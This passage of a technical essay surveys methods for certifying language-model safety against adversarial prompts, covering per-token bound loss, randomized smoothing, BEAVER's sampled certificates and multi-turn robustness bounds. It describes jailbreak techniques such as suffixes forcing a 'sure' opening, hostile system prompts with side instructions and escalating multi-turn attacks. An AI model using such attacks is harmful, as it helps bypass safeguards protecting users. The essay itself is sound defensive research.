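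By the same arithmetic, a verifier would need tight bounds on each token's probability. To prove that responses pass with probability at least 0.9, it adds up lower bounds on the probabilities of the passing responses. If the bounds lose 5% per token, the bound for a 32-token response is 0.95³² = 19% of its true probability, so the proof fails even if every response passes. The loss would have to stay below about 0.33% per token for 32-token responses and 0.11% for 100-token responses.

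A proof that every prompt in a region is risky can tolerate much larger errors. On toxicity, BEAVER showed that Gemma-3-12B's failing responses had a total probability of at least 0.68 on average. If that bound shrank by 5% at each of 32 tokens, it would still be 0.13, above the 0.1 threshold for a risky prompt.

Multiplied errors also matter less if harm is rare. If the original prompt produced harmful text with probability at most 10⁻⁶, a factor of 131 would still keep that probability below 0.00014 for every other prompt in the region. But someone would first have to prove the 10⁻⁶ bound, which requires far more precision than BEAVER reached on toxicity.

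The model's own mistakes spread in a similar way. Ghitu and Wicker point out that changing one token alters the distribution of every token after it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that an early deviation raises the chance of further errors at every later position, unless an oracle inspects the unfinished text and corrects the deviation before the model continues. The paper uses this to explain why grammar-guided generation helps with code and JSON but not with creative writing, where quality depends on tokens the model hasn't generated yet. A region verifier would also benefit from properties that can be checked on unfinished text. It can close a branch at the first forbidden command, but for a property of the finished text it has to carry its errors to the end of the output.

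### Smoothing the oracle's verdict

Randomized smoothing avoids these problems by never looking inside the model. In the most general of the three routes that *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* sets out, the chatbot f answers many noisy copies z of a prompt, an oracle O gives each answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if not, and the method averages the verdicts:

g(x) = average of O(f(z)) over noisy copies z of x.

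Like a detector's score, g(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the masking certificate carries over. For a prompt x′ with d changed tokens and a masking probability of β, it gives

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

This has the form of the joint claim. It covers every prompt within the edit budget and responses of any length, and the oracle can be a judge, a program that runs code, or a check of a mathematical answer. Nothing is multiplied over the length of the response, because each verdict applies to the whole text.

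The bound is too weak to be useful, though. The researchers usually set β to at most 0.25. With two changed tokens and a perfect score on the original prompt, this guarantees only that at least 0.25² = 0.0625, or about 6%, of responses are safe. Raising the guarantee to 90% would require a β of about 0.95, which hides 19 of every 20 tokens. A chatbot that can't read a harmful request will rarely answer it, so g(x) would probably be close to 1, but the chatbot couldn't read harmless requests either.

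They therefore certify a detector, an approach they call an "ad hoc workaround". This works because a detector's score only has to stay above the threshold for the system to refuse, so the only drawback of a tiny threshold is false alarms. For a response, the threshold is the guarantee itself, and the one they use for detectors would guarantee safety for almost no responses.

Their remaining approach certifies that the model's first word isn't "sure", the word many attacks try to force. They require the probability of avoiding "sure" to exceed 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size. Some token always has a probability of at least 1/|V|, so a token below that level can't be the most likely one. With 50,257 tokens, the threshold is 0.99998. By the masking bound, certifying against even one changed token would then require hiding nearly all of the prompt. The property also wouldn't cover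 attacks that aim for a different opening.

The general route's bound is already the best possible for a verifier that knows only g(x). A somewhat tighter bound may exist if every verdict is exactly 0 or 1, but the general algorithm for it is impractical for large language models. The researchers suggest adding information about the network, such as a limit on how fast its output can change (a Lipschitz bound). Agarwal and colleagues doubt that global limits suit language models, because they measure distances between embeddings instead of strings and become looser with every layer. They also require attention weights to be spread evenly, whereas algorithmic tasks require attention to particular tokens. Limits that hold only near a given prompt might avoid some of these problems.

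### Certificates for sampled prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues make a claim about the whole response, but not about every prompt. They draw the 300 prompts for each BEAVER task at random from a distribution they defined. They build the hostile system prompts that accompany the requests from a persona, such as a database assistant that restores corrupted records. After each sentence of the persona, they insert each of 20 or more side instructions, such as "Do not redact the email address", with probability 0.05.

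The number of sampled prompts that BEAVER proves risky gives a confidence interval for the share of the prompt distribution that BEAVER would classify as risky. Because unresolved prompts count as not risky, the interval's lower end is also a lower confidence bound on the share of prompts that are truly risky.

| Task | Prompts in the distribution | Certified risky share, lowest of five models | Certified risky share, highest of five models |
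|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 10,000 | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| Insecure code | 4,096 | 27.1% | 45.9% |
| Toxicity | 5,000 | 13.8% | 90.3% |

The figures are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, so on the privacy task, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for each model, with 95% confidence. In their introduction, Wadhwa and colleagues apply the 42% figure to all three tasks, but their results for code and toxicity contradict this.

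The true share of risky prompts can be higher than the upper ends of the intervals. For Qwen3-4B on code, 103 of the 300 prompts were risky and another 143 were unresolved, so the true share could be far above its interval's upper end of 40%.

These statements describe a proportion of one constructed distribution, so a deployer whose users write different prompts would have to draw a new sample. Even good results would fall short of the joint claim. If all 300 prompts had been certified safe, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share would still be about 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 privacy prompts, and an attacker needs only one unsafe prompt.

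Yet the distributions are finite, and BEAVER handles 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one GPU (two GPUs for the largest model). At that rate, checking all 4,096 code prompts would take less than six hours and require no confidence interval. If every prompt were found safe, this would establish the joint claim for a region of 4,096 prompts and responses of up to 32 tokens. The largest synonym region that Huang and colleagues checked exhaustively was about the same size. So the joint claim is feasible for regions that a computer can list, though in practice a single unresolved prompt would block it.

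### Conversations of several turns

Liu and colleagues go beyond the joint claim by considering an attacker who reads the conversation so far and picks each message from those within five character edits of a reference message. They define k-turn robustness as the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that all k responses are safe.

If each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever has happened before, a k-turn conversation is safe with probability at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this bound is 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20. Liu and colleagues try to improve on it. They represent a conversation by an embedding, group the embeddings into clusters called modes, and bound the chance of staying safe within a mode separately from the chance of staying safe while moving between modes. They also define safety persistence: with probability at least β, the next state is safe and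 keeps at least a fixed share of the current state's distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of β^k.

The table shows their combined bounds next to the share of conversations that stayed safe in tests, where scripted questions escalated from harmless to harmful.

| Model | 5 turns: bound | 5 turns: test | 10 turns: bound | 10 turns: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
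| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |

For Llama-2 the bound falls to 0.02 after 20 turns.

Some of these numbers can't be right. Liu and colleagues say that persistence helps when b exceeds p, but b can never exceed p, because the event behind b requires the turn to be safe and also to meet a distance condition. For Llama-2, they use 0.79 for b and 0.78 for p. Their combined formula multiplies the mode bound by an extra factor of b for each change of mode, so it can't exceed the mode bound, but they report 0.36 for the combined formula and 0.34 for modes alone.

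The mode bound also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the mode changes, and the attacker influences the topic. In one example, assuming at most three changes of mode in 20 turns gives 0.243, about twice the simple bound. If the attacker could force a change at every turn, and each change were safe with probability 0.7 as in the example, the bound would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.001.

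Several of the assumptions can be checked, and at least one fails. The theory requires the modes to cover every safe state. Liu and colleagues build them from 500 harmless conversations and draw each boundary at the 90th percentile of distances from the cluster's centre, which leaves about a tenth of those conversations outside their own mode. Conversations under attack are probably even further out. Liu and colleagues also derive persistence from limits on how fast the state can change, but acknowledge that this gives b = 0 in many practical settings.

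Sampling can't check the central assumption. The bounds need the worst case over every state in a mode and every permitted message, but the estimates come from 100 random samples per mode. A confidence interval from these samples describes the average turn, and the samples would probably miss a dangerous message that makes up one in a thousand of those permitted. Establishing the worst case for even one turn would require the single-turn joint claim, which no method in the table supplies without strong conditions.

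The default oracle is another difficulty. It marks a response as safe if it contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", and as unsafe if it contains a listed keyword but no refusal phrase. A single word can change this verdict while barely moving the conversation's embedding, so the embedding's distance from the "unsafe region" may have little to do with the verdict.

The tests don't validate the bounds, because a bound that is too high can still lie below the results of a weak attack. The scripted attack was weaker than the adaptive one it imitates, for which Liu and colleagues cite near-perfect success against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. Even if every proof were correct, their certificate wouldn't cover the adaptive attack, because that attack rewrites whole messages instead of changing five characters.

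### What result would settle the question

For some regions the joint claim is probably false. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes an attack on undefended Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of 50 harmful requests, the attack found a suffix after which a word-based judge no longer classified the response as a refusal. These responses need not be harmful, but if the oracle is "the model refuses", they are counterexamples, and better verification methods could not prove the claim for the models as they stand.

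For regions where the claim may be true, the known limits rule out most black-box approaches. Querying every prompt takes too long, and smoothing gives only weak guarantees at noise levels that keep a chatbot useful. A verifier therefore has to exploit the region's structure, as Agarwal and colleagues conclude. Regions defined by word lists or edit budgets have compact descriptions that it could use, but there is not yet a way to combine these descriptions with the model's weights to bound the probabilities of whole responses.

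A test of such a method could start with a region small enough to list. The experimenters would fix an open model, an oracle and a few thousand prompts, and run BEAVER on each prompt to bracket the lowest passing probability in the region. The new verifier would then have to prove nearly the same value without checking each prompt separately. If it succeeded, they could move to a region that no computer can list, such as the 42 billion texts within two token changes of a ten-word question, and to responses of 100 tokens or more. A proof there with τ = 0.9, on a model that people use and without untested assumptions about the attack, would show that the joint claim can be proved. The experimenters would need to track the loss per token, because the calculation above allows only about 0.1% at 100 tokens.

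A negative answer would need a proof that, even with access to the weights, a verifier takes time proportional to the number of prompts to compute even an approximate bound on the passing probability, for models of the kind that developers train. Ataei's proof that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard doesn't show this, since a verifier only needs a bound that is good enough on the model at hand.
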